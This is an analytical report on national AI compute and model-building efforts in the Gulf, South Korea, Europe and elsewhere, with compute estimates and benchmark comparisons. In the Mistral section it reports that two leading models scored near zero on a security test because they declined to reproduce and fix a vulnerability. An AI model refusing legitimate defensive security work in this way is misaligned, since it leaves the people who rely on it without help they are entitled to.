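Published reports differ on how much capacity Stargate UAE's $30 billion price covers. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, quotes the minister, Omar Al Olama, as giving that price for a 5 GW campus. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost about $175 billion. Reuters much more plausibly gives $30 billion as the cost of Stargate UAE's single gigawatt, for which Epoch AI projects $37.9 billion.

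### What is running

Stargate UAE had no operating capacity when Epoch AI updated its entry on the site on 23 November 2026. Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings, of 100 MW each, would be running on 1 December. But its latest satellite image of the site was a year old, so the projection is weak evidence that the buildings opened on time.

There is better evidence that construction is far along. In February the contractor ALEC told investors that the structures were up and that electrical and mechanical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August Khazna had enclosed both buildings and was installing equipment.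 One of its executives said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that customers would get their capacity before the end of the year.

These are mostly claims by people with a stake in the project, and they don't always agree. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes officials promising 500 MW by the end of the year, two and a half times the usual figure of 200 MW. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late, according to Epoch AI, so this one could be delayed too. A reasonable guess is that the first 200 MW will open within months, if part of it hasn't already.

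The rest of the campus is much less certain. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the later phases over several sites after Iran's attacks on the region. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

Microsoft already runs AI chips in the UAE. Computer Weekly (2025) reports that the company had installed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and had permission to send the equivalent of 60,400 more. A GB300-class GPU is about eight times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so by that measure the additional chips would amount to about 7,500 modern GPUs. Microsoft says it uses its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, so the chips run inference for customers. Microsoft and G42 have also announced another 200 MW of data centre capacity, to be ready by the end of 2026, according to Parameter's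 *Microsoft MSFT Stock*, an investor news item.

### The K2 and Falcon models

MBZUAI's K2 models are the best evidence that the UAE can do more than host and buy. *K2-V2* (2025), the university's technical report on the model of that name, describes a from-scratch model with 70 billion parameters, all of which it uses at each step. The team trained it first on 12.25 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives:

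6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 12.25 × 10¹² ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about two and a half times the estimate for South Korea's A.X K1 and about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. The 35,000 processors in the earlier worked example could complete the training in about two days. In 2025, Washington approved chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, so the UAE should have little trouble getting enough chips to train models of this size.

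K2-V2 was an unusually open and self-reliant project, but it still drew on other countries' work. The K2 team used a small model from the French company Mistral to write part of the training data, question-and-answer pairs totalling about 950 billion words. This doesn't make the UAE dependent on the company, because the Mistral model's weights are public and the text already exists.

MBZUAI built the first version of its reasoning model, K2 Think, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and released it in September 2025. The second version, released in January 2026 with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, is based on K2-V2 instead. MBZUAI calls it the UAE's first fully sovereign reasoning model, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026). This is a fair description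 of the weights, though some of the training questions came from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset.

The K2 team says that K2-V2 beats Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, and approaches Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba released in April 2025. So by its developers' own account, K2-V2 in December 2025 had not quite caught up with an open Chinese model that was more than seven months old. The team has a stronger claim to leading among "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and methods along with the weights, but very few leading developers compete in this category.

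In September 2026 MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a set of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) does not give the training compute, but the model's size puts rough limits on it. With 23 billion active parameters, the model would need to train on 37 trillion tokens to match the compute of K2-V2, and on about 725 trillion, more than twice the estimated world stock of high-quality text, to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. Later stages of training add to the total, but they are very unlikely to close a gap that large.

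MBZUAI claims state-of-the-art results only for the three smallest models, and only among models of similar size. Its stated aim for the largest is to compete with leading open-weight models. If it matched the best of them, it would be only a few months behind the best closed models, but independent tests would need to confirm this. The university also promised to publish the training data, which was still missing a day after the launch (Cornelißen, 2026, *K2 Horizon*).

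TII had the earlier Emirati success with Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model it trained from scratch in 2023 on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2-V2, released 27 months later, used only about a third more compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, as it has at the frontier, it would have increased more than 35-fold over the same period. The UAE's largest known training runs have barely grown, although K2-V2 made better use of its compute.

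TII has also worked on smaller models with an unusual design. A standard language model uses "attention", which compares each new token with all the earlier ones and takes a lot of computation on long texts. Each layer of Falcon-H1 runs attention alongside a method that takes less computation and keeps a running summary of fixed size. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests a way of generating text faster on versions of Falcon-H1 with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Researchers outside TII evidently find the design worth studying, though models this small aren't meant to compete at the frontier.

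### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia has concentrated its efforts on one company, Humain, while Abu Dhabi has spread its efforts over several institutions. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. In November 2026 the oil company Saudi Aramco took a 49% stake and the PIF kept 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

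Humain plans about 3 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. It is also targeting 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The projects that it has described in detail are much smaller:

- Nvidia's chips account for up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 14 MW should start arriving in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027, subject to final agreements.
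- AMD's chips account for up to 250 MW over the next two to three years, starting with 25 MW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إيه إم دي» تطوران بنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بـ250 ميغاواط في السعودية* (2026). A venture with AMD and the network company Cisco aims for 1 GW by 2030.
- At Oxagon, on the Red Sea, Humain and the data-centre company DataVolt have 100 MW under construction. The first phase is designed for 360 MW, with capacity becoming available from the end of 2027.
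- Humain and xAI are planning a site of more than 500 MW, and Amazon plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*.

If Humain finished all 84 MW from Nvidia, AMD's 250 MW, the first 100 MW at Oxagon and 500 MW for xAI during 2027, the total would be 934 MW. Amazon's GPUs would add about 350 MW if they each use as much power as those in Humain's 14 MW order, bringing the total to roughly 1.3 GW. Reaching 1.7 GW in 2027 looks out of reach unless Humain has other projects or counts contracted capacity towards its target.

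Some of the hardware is already working. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported that Humain opened a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips in August 2026, with government and business customers. The AMD cluster is also live. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States, but the first AMD deployment is only 25 MW. Humain received its first shipment of Nvidia's latest chips in late 2025, but it is unclear how many have arrived since.

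The main Saudi models are called ALLaM. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, developed the first ones before Humain existed. It built some by further training Meta's Llama 2 and trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training that version took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute for K2-V2.

Humain now uses ALLaM as the basis of Humain Chat, an Arabic chatbot with which it hopes to reach more than 400 million Arabic speakers. It also plans to use Nvidia's open Nemotron models in training ALLaM, and it has an agreement with Mistral to develop sovereign AI for the region. Saudi Arabia therefore has some experience of training its own models, but it is relying heavily on foreign developers for its next steps.

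### Qatar

Qatar started later and has put more of its money into outside companies. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, is a known investor in Anthropic. In December 2025 the fund launched a national AI company, Qai. Qai and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield then announced a $20 billion joint venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. At the $35 billion per gigawatt used above, this would pay for just under 600 MW if the partners spent all of it on AI data centres.

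Qatar also has a language model, Fanar, developed by the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The institute trained one version, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch on about a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and computer code. That took roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for K2-V2. Another version builds on Google's open-weight Gemma 2. Like ALLaM, Fanar is mainly an attempt to get good Arabic at a modest cost.

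### From announcement to operation

The table gives capacity in megawatts. A dash means there is no clear figure for that stage. Humain's overall target overlaps with its individual projects, so the columns can't be added up.

| Project | Announced | Financed | Under construction or installation | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Stargate UAE | 1,000 | — | 200 | 0 on 23 November 2026 |
| UAE: later phases of the campus | 4,000 | — | — | 0 |
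| UAE: Microsoft and G42 expansion | 200 | — | — | — |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's overall target | 3,000 by 2030 | Chips for 25; grid links for up to 1,000 | See the projects below | See the projects below |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's latest Nvidia deal | 84 | — | 14 from late 2026 | — |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain, AMD and Cisco | 1,000 by 2030 | — | Up to 25 | Part of the first 25 |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain and DataVolt at Oxagon | 360 in the first phase | — | 100 | 0 |
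| Saudi Arabia: Humain and xAI | More than 500 | — | — | — |
| Qatar: Qai and Brookfield | $20 billion | — | — | — |

Finance is the hardest stage to confirm. Governments and state companies can pay for construction themselves without announcing a loan, so a project with a dash in that column may still have money. Even a signed loan may cover only part of the cost. A Saudi state fund agreed in November 2026 to lend Humain up to about $290 million for 25 MW of chips. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the chips and their buildings would cost about $875 million.

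The Middle East has roughly 1 GW of data centre capacity of all types in operation, 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning, according to estimates from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would have five times the region's current operating capacity.

### Energy, money and speed

The Gulf's most obvious advantage is energy, but the UAE doesn't have gigawatts of spare electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an analysis by the adviser Andrea Zanon, puts the country's consumption in 2025 at about 173 TWh, of which data centres used about 3 TWh. At full load, Stargate UAE would use nearly three times as much as those data centres did, and the full campus would add a quarter to national demand.

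The UAE can build power plants quickly. State-backed companies have financed a $6.1 billion project that combines solar panels and batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027. They are also building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. A 2.6 GW gas plant should open in 2029 and serve cities and industry as well as data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026).

Zanon argues that coordination is a bigger advantage than energy. In the UAE, state-backed entities plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together. An American developer can wait years for a grid connection, behind projects totalling about 2,300 GW.

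This is a good argument about the wait before construction starts, but the building work itself doesn't look especially fast. Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, and Epoch AI's median projection has the full gigawatt running in January 2028. That is about two and a half years, compared with about two years for large American sites. Khazna's executive said he had never seen such a large project move so fast, but his company is building it.

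Spreading the campus over several sites, as planned, could also make it less suitable for training models. Each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so a network of smaller sites would suit inference better.

The Gulf governments have plenty of money, but Humain's plans suggest that even their funding has limits. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to rely less on shareholders. The company is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from a domestic data-centre fund and wants to sign up customers before it builds.

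This is sensible business, but it commits much of the compute to foreign customers. An unnamed American client is due to get 50 of the 84 MW in the latest Nvidia deal. Nebius, a cloud company, has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon. A data centre that depends on tenants to cover its costs can't easily set aside most of its chips for a national training run.

### The shortage of researchers

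The evidence that the Gulf lacks experienced researchers is mostly indirect. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. Hector Liu, who heads the Silicon Valley laboratory, is one of two contacts named in the K2-V2 report. An AI laboratory in California is not unusual, but it suggests that Abu Dhabi can't yet persuade enough experienced researchers to move there. Humain's agreement with Mistral also suggests that the Gulf is short of such researchers.

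MBZUAI is also training 80,000 federal employees as "agentic AI experts", according to WAM. The course presumably teaches them to use AI systems. That may help the government get some value from the UAE's compute, but it won't give the country thousands of people who can train a frontier model.

The K2-V2 report shows a local team learning from a large run. The learning rate, which controls how much a model's parameters change after each batch, normally falls as training goes on. In small trials with a model of 257 million parameters, lowering it to zero worked well. In the main run, the team found that progress stalled once the rate dropped below 1% of its peak, so it set a minimum rate. If the UAE keeps training large models, it will slowly build a team of its own, though that team has never run a training job close to frontier size.

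### Where each state stands

Qatar has a foothold in two of the four positions set out at the start, which range from hosting data centres to training frontier models independently. It is planning to host or own data centres through Qai, and with Fanar it has trained a small model from scratch. This shows that a country doesn't have to move through the positions in order. A small training run needs few chips, so a research institute can do one long before its government builds a big data centre.

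Saudi Arabia hosts foreign companies and owns some compute. It also has a modest claim to training its own models through ALLaM, but the version trained from scratch was small, and Humain now works closely with foreign developers. For now, Saudi Arabia is best described as an owner of compute. If even half of the 3 GW planned for 2030 is built, it will own far more, though perhaps mostly for others to use.

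The UAE is clearly further along than the other two states. It hosts data centres for Microsoft and will host them for OpenAI, and G42 owns chips. TII and MBZUAI have both trained large models from scratch, and the UAE is the only one of the three states where more than one group has done so using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It can therefore train its own models, though they are well behind the frontier.

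Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate to provide the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. If the UAE used this capacity itself, it could train a model with roughly 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on the assumptions of the earlier worked example. That is about 150 times the compute for K2-V2.

OpenAI is the expected user of the UAE's largest cluster, and no Emirati team has managed a job of that size. If G42 took the chips back, it would risk losing its supply of new ones. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is gaining autonomy by becoming part of America's computing network. That may be true of its bargaining power, but for training frontier models, it mostly means that the cluster has an American user.

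The UAE says publicly that it doesn't want to break away from the United States. "We are not hedging," its ambassador in Washington said in May. That position could change, and a government that did want independence would have good reason not to say so. G42 and Core42 can buy American chips without individual licences until 6 April 2027, unless the US government changes the terms.

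## Partner models outside the Gulf and their distance from the frontier

The French company Mistral has probably used much more training compute than the UAE used for K2-V2 or South Korea used for A.X K1. An independent benchmarking firm ranks Mistral's newest model as the best from outside the United States and China, but several Chinese open-weight models still beat it.

### What the CNAS index counts

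The Sovereign AI Index from CNAS, with data to June 2026, lists 184 projects in 67 countries. Infrastructure makes up 59% of them, models 32% and data 9%. India has the most projects, with 11, but 40% of the countries have only one.

Spending is far more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of disclosed investment, and the ten biggest spenders, led by the UAE and Japan, account for about 90%. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. At the prices used earlier, about $83,000 per GPU including the building, $300 million would buy around 3,600 GPUs.

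"Disclosed" investment mixes plans with money already spent, and the dollar figures are a poor guide to how much computing capacity anyone has. CNAS gives a budget of $3.54 billion for one cloud service in Abu Dhabi with just over 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is more than ten times what those GPUs would cost at $83,000 each, so most of the money presumably pays for other things. The amount invested in South Korea's A.X K1 is undisclosed. Still, the UAE and Japan are so far ahead in disclosed investment that they probably do spend the most.

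About half of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed American partner, and Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April 2026, but this does not necessarily show growing independence, because the partner figures can miss reliance on American chips. For example, CNAS names only Korean partners for A.X K1, although SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips.

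CNAS counts 21 models trained from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Their share of all projects is less clear than the count, because 21 is a third of the roughly 63 model projects in the index, but CNAS's August commentary puts the share at about 40%. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

### Whose models do governments build on?

Most national models with a known origin are fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. CNAS could identify the base model for 25 projects, 14 of which use Meta's Llama. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second.

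American companies supply three-fifths of the foreign base models, but Chinese models are spreading. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift newsletter post by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's authors, tracks the change through the end of 2025. Only one project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Alibaba's Qwen before 2025. New projects adopted Qwen in every quarter of that year, two of them in Thailand. CNAS now finds Chinese base models in six countries, including Kazakhstan, where the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support.

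Mistral did worse as a supplier. After Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, no new government project chose a Mistral model for the rest of the year, although European governments often discussed AI sovereignty. Several European projects trained models from scratch instead, including Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM.

These choices depend on what a few companies decide to publish. Chavez reports that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen.

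### South Korea's competition

South Korea makes its national developers compete. In 2025 the science ministry picked five teams and asked them to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The teams must train their models from scratch, and in January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because it had fine-tuned foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*.

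SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, is unusually well documented. In *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company describes how it started from the chips it had and worked out how large a model it could afford. It expected to run 1,024 Nvidia H200s for about 75 days, or 6.48 million seconds, with each chip doing 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

1,024 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ × 6.48 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A.X K1, the 519-billion-parameter model it designed around this budget, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the earlier estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 250 times as much. The 35,000 processors in the earlier worked example could do all of A.X K1's main training in about 18 hours.

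The chips also ran more slowly than SK Telecom had planned. A.X K1 is a "mixture of experts", a model in which most of the parameters sit in specialised blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different blocks, so they must constantly send data to one another. In the first configuration, the network limited each chip to about a quarter of the planned speed. Splitting the blocks among 8 chips instead of 32, along with other changes to how the work was divided, nearly tripled the speed. Less precise arithmetic and other improvements helped too, but the chips were still about a fifth slower than planned. SK Telecom made up the difference by adding 512 chips several days into the run.

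Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply that xAI got nearly twice as many operations a second from each H100 as SK Telecom got from each H200, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. Teams learn how to get more out of each chip only from large runs, and SK Telecom now has engineers who have run into this problem and partly solved it.

SK Telecom compared the finished model, A.X K1, with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. A.X K1 scored slightly higher than both on a mathematics competition, with 89.8 against 88.4 and 86.0. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored only 36, while the Chinese models scored 53 and 54. Its results in Korean were mixed, although the company claims a distinctive advantage in the language. It narrowly led on one test of general knowledge but trailed by more than ten points on another test, KoBALT. SK Telecom attributes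 the weaker results mainly to having less compute.

### A national champion or a frontier laboratory?

In August 2026 the ministry cut the competition to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It eliminated Motif Technologies, whose Motif 3 had the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Motif did worse on usability, while Upstage got credit for putting its model into Daum, a Korean internet portal.

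That is a reasonable way to choose a model for Korean companies and public offices, but not to choose a team to catch up with OpenAI.

The ministry says the gap is narrowing. The best Korean model trailed the world leader by 19 points in January and by 16 in August, when Motif 3 scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to 이's Newspim report, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The best Korean score therefore rose from 63% to 75% of the leader's. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two readings appear to come from different versions of the index. The August score also belongs to the team the ministry had just eliminated.

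The remaining teams are building larger models. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, and that one of LG's research heads argues small models alone can't close the gap with the big foreign companies. The state's help is still modest, at about 1,000 Nvidia B200s in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first. Even if each team gets that many, it would have only about one and a half times the computing power that SK Telecom used for A.X K1.

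The government seems to have accepted that this competition won't produce a frontier model. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, it plans a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier programme from March 2027. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon says the existing project will spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the new one will deal with cyber threats and hard scientific problems.

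Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two can coexist. If the frontier programme succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to use its model instead of the national one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original project was also supposed to produce a frontier model. He wants the government to say what the new programme should achieve and by when, because the frontier will be different next year.

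If South Korea spent its whole $3.5 billion budget on GB300-class processors and the buildings to house them, at the prices given earlier, it would get about 42,000 processors. They could do roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is more than 150 times the compute used to train the Korean model A.X K1, but still less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

### Mistral, the strongest test case

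Mistral is the best test of how far a developer in a partner state can get. It trains its own models, runs its own data centres and has customers in many countries. In October 2026 it released a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses roughly 50 billion of them for each token.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Under the worked example's assumptions, that many GPUs could do about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about 6% of the estimate for Grok 4. The figure would double if Mistral was counting two-GPU superchips. Even the lower figure is probably too high for the first stage of training, because that much compute could process about 96 trillion tokens, nearly a third of the estimated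 world stock of high-quality text.

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, called the preview the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives these scores, all from version 4.3.2 of the index:

| Model | Developer | Parameters, total / active | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
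| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1.0 trillion / 42 billion | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion / 40 billion | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 44 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 320 billion / 18 billion | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion / 16 billion | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | Mistral | 1.05 trillion / 49–52 billion | 38 | $1.13 |

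All five models above Mistral's are Chinese and open-weight, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.3-Flash does better than Large 4 with less than a third of the parameters. Mistral can legally buy Nvidia's best chips and its Chinese rivals can't, so legal access to chips doesn't explain why Mistral is behind them. The Chinese companies may still have more compute, through smuggled or rented chips, or they may have better methods and data.

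Artificial Analysis changed its index between scoring Motif 3 at 47 and the Large 4 preview at 38, so the two scores are not directly comparable. It has apparently changed the index again since then, as its *Mistral* page now gives the preview 25 points and a later version of Large 4 only 26. Comparisons across versions of the index, such as the Korean ministry's, can easily mislead.

Mistral does better in cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then fixing it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% because they declined tasks. Mistral also says it ranks among the top five in the world on Artificial Analysis' overall cyber index. On another of the index's three tests, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 only 16%.

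The ranking therefore reflects a model's refusals as well as its capability. Refusing less is still a selling point, since a security team in the middle of an attack can't do much with a more capable model that refuses to help.

### Mistral's data centres

Mistral has more chips than it used for Large 4. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reported plans for 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips at a site in Essonne, near Paris. If all of them trained a single model for 100 days, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

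But Mistral built this service to rent compute to others, and its first partners include the bank BNP Paribas and the defence company Thales. Like Humain in Saudi Arabia, Mistral has to divide its chips between its own models and the customers who help pay for the chips.

That tension will probably grow. Mistral wants up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030, which would cost about $35 billion at Bernstein's estimated price per gigawatt. It is asking companies and institutions to commit long term to using European compute, which should make the expansion easier to finance but also commits capacity in advance. Mistral is also giving customers more access to other developers' open models. These include Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis, so European customers can already get a Chinese model from Europe's leading AI company.

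The French government wants Europe to buy more from companies like Mistral. In November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron called for a European preference in public procurement, complaining that the EU was the only place with "a non-European preference de facto", as CSET reports. More public contracts would give Mistral steadier income, but its chips would still come from Nvidia.

### Japan, India, Britain and the EU

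Japan is hard to judge because its spending is much more visible than its results. Its economy ministry has a programme to support domestic cloud computing. Chavez lists Japan with India, Germany and South Korea as countries whose from-scratch projects aim at the frontier. But if Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, no Japanese model has reached even the level of the better Chinese open models. Like every other partner, Japan still builds its AI computing on American technology.

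India has spread its efforts more widely. Like South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, it is one of the few places with working programmes for compute, models and data. In the first half of 2026 it added four infrastructure programmes, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. The Indian developer Sarvam makes models for Indian languages, and the government showed these models at its AI summit in Delhi in February 2026.

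This is a sensible aim for a country with so many languages. India also designs some of its own chips, but CSET finds that Indian developers still rely on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Britain also has programmes at all three layers, but it stands out more for testing other countries' models. Its AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability mentioned earlier only a week after Moonshot announced the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe another of these tests, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. This kind of testing helps Britain decide which foreign models to trust, but doesn't give it a model to fall back on if it loses access to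 them.

The EU shares the cost of computing among its members through EuroHPC, which co-finances "AI factories" that combine supercomputers with free help for companies and researchers. One AI factory, a health project in north-western Spain, has a total budget of $97 million. Even if all of that went on GPUs and buildings, it would pay for only about 1,200 GPUs, similar to the number SK Telecom used when it began training A.X K1.

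The EU also plans much larger "gigafactories". Macron wants sovereignty to be one of the criteria for choosing them, but European ownership wouldn't by itself remove the need for American chips. To produce a frontier model, a gigafactory would need a team able to use most of its capacity for one large training run. If it divides that capacity among hundreds of companies and universities, it could be very useful to them without ever producing such a model.

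### What a weaker model is good for

Switzerland's Apertus is well behind the frontier but still useful. The Swiss trained it from scratch, and the canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, so the canton gets good translations without sending its documents to a foreign company.

Ticino's example is a stronger argument for local control than for training a model from scratch. Llama Scout is also open-weight, so Ticino could have fine-tuned it and run it on its own machines. Much of the advantage may come from the fine-tuning. With Apertus, the Swiss also know how the model was made and don't need Meta to publish another version.

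Other governments are choosing similarly narrow uses for their models. South Korea has a project to build a model for shipbuilding, and Taiwan has one for finance. These industries have private data that foreign developers can't easily get, so a specialised model may beat a stronger general one at particular tasks. A weaker model is much less useful when an opponent has a better one, as in cyber defence, or when the task is too hard for it.

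### Is anyone closing the gap?

Of the US partners outside the Gulf, South Korea has the best claim to becoming an independent centre of frontier AI development, but the evidence is thin. Its models' benchmark scores have risen quickly, and its developers have done well with very little compute. For example, the Korean model A.X K1 could match good Chinese models at competition mathematics after a training run that was very small by the standards of American laboratories. The leading models are improving so fast that even keeping the gap constant is an achievement.

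The planned frontier programme would narrow the compute gap but leave most of it in place. Today's largest training run might be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, on the rough guess made earlier. If that grows fivefold by the end of 2027, the largest run will use about 80 times as much compute as the whole Korean budget could buy for a 100-day run. Korean companies may add their own chips, and the government may spend more, but matching the leaders would take a much larger budget.

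Mistral is closer to the frontier in absolute terms, but there is no good evidence that it is catching up. If it were, it should at least be overtaking the Chinese open models, but five of them are still ahead. The growing number of models trained from scratch elsewhere mostly shows that more countries can now train a modest model.

### Would pooling resources help?

Several partners might fund a frontier laboratory together if none can afford one alone. For countries without a frontier developer, Woodward and Rogoyski propose "pooled regional capability", guaranteed access to foreign models, and open-weight models as a backup. Singapore also mentions pooling resources with like-minded countries in its national strategy.

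European allies of the United States paid for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could deny them its GPS signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same motive in AI. Galileo shows that allies will spend heavily to avoid depending on Washington, and that they can do it together. But a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation system remains useful for many years, so a shared AI laboratory would need its members to agree on a much larger budget every year.

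The hardware for a training run at the guessed scale of today's frontier models would cost around $53 billion, about 15 times the budget of South Korea's planned programme. Europe, Japan and South Korea could raise that much together if they considered it urgent enough. Pooling would also let scarce researchers work in one team instead of several small ones. The members would still have to buy American chips, but Washington would find it harder to refuse a group of large customers than any one of them.

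Existing pools are much less ambitious. EuroHPC shares the cost of computers, and an initiative at the University of Cape Town aims to give about 300 researchers at five or more African institutions access to shared GPUs within three years. Of the 50 national language-model projects in Chavez's data, 43 publish their weights or have promised to. These efforts give more people access to AI, but none devotes enough chips to a single model to challenge the leaders.

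A serious attempt would instead have to give most of the money and chips to a single team. Mistral is the obvious candidate, because it already has the engineers, the data centres and a trillion-parameter model. But South Korea and Japan would be paying to depend on a French company rather than an American one, and both have domestic developers who would want the money.

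## How Washington controls the chips partners can buy

A laboratory that Europe, Japan and South Korea funded together would still run on chips covered by American export rules, as every large cluster in the Gulf does. Washington has rewritten those rules several times since 2022, most recently in November 2026. At present, Japanese companies can usually buy Nvidia's best chips without applying to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Saudi companies have to apply first, as do some companies in the UAE.

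### How a China policy reached the Gulf

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the restrictions, and from 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to send such chips to the Gulf.

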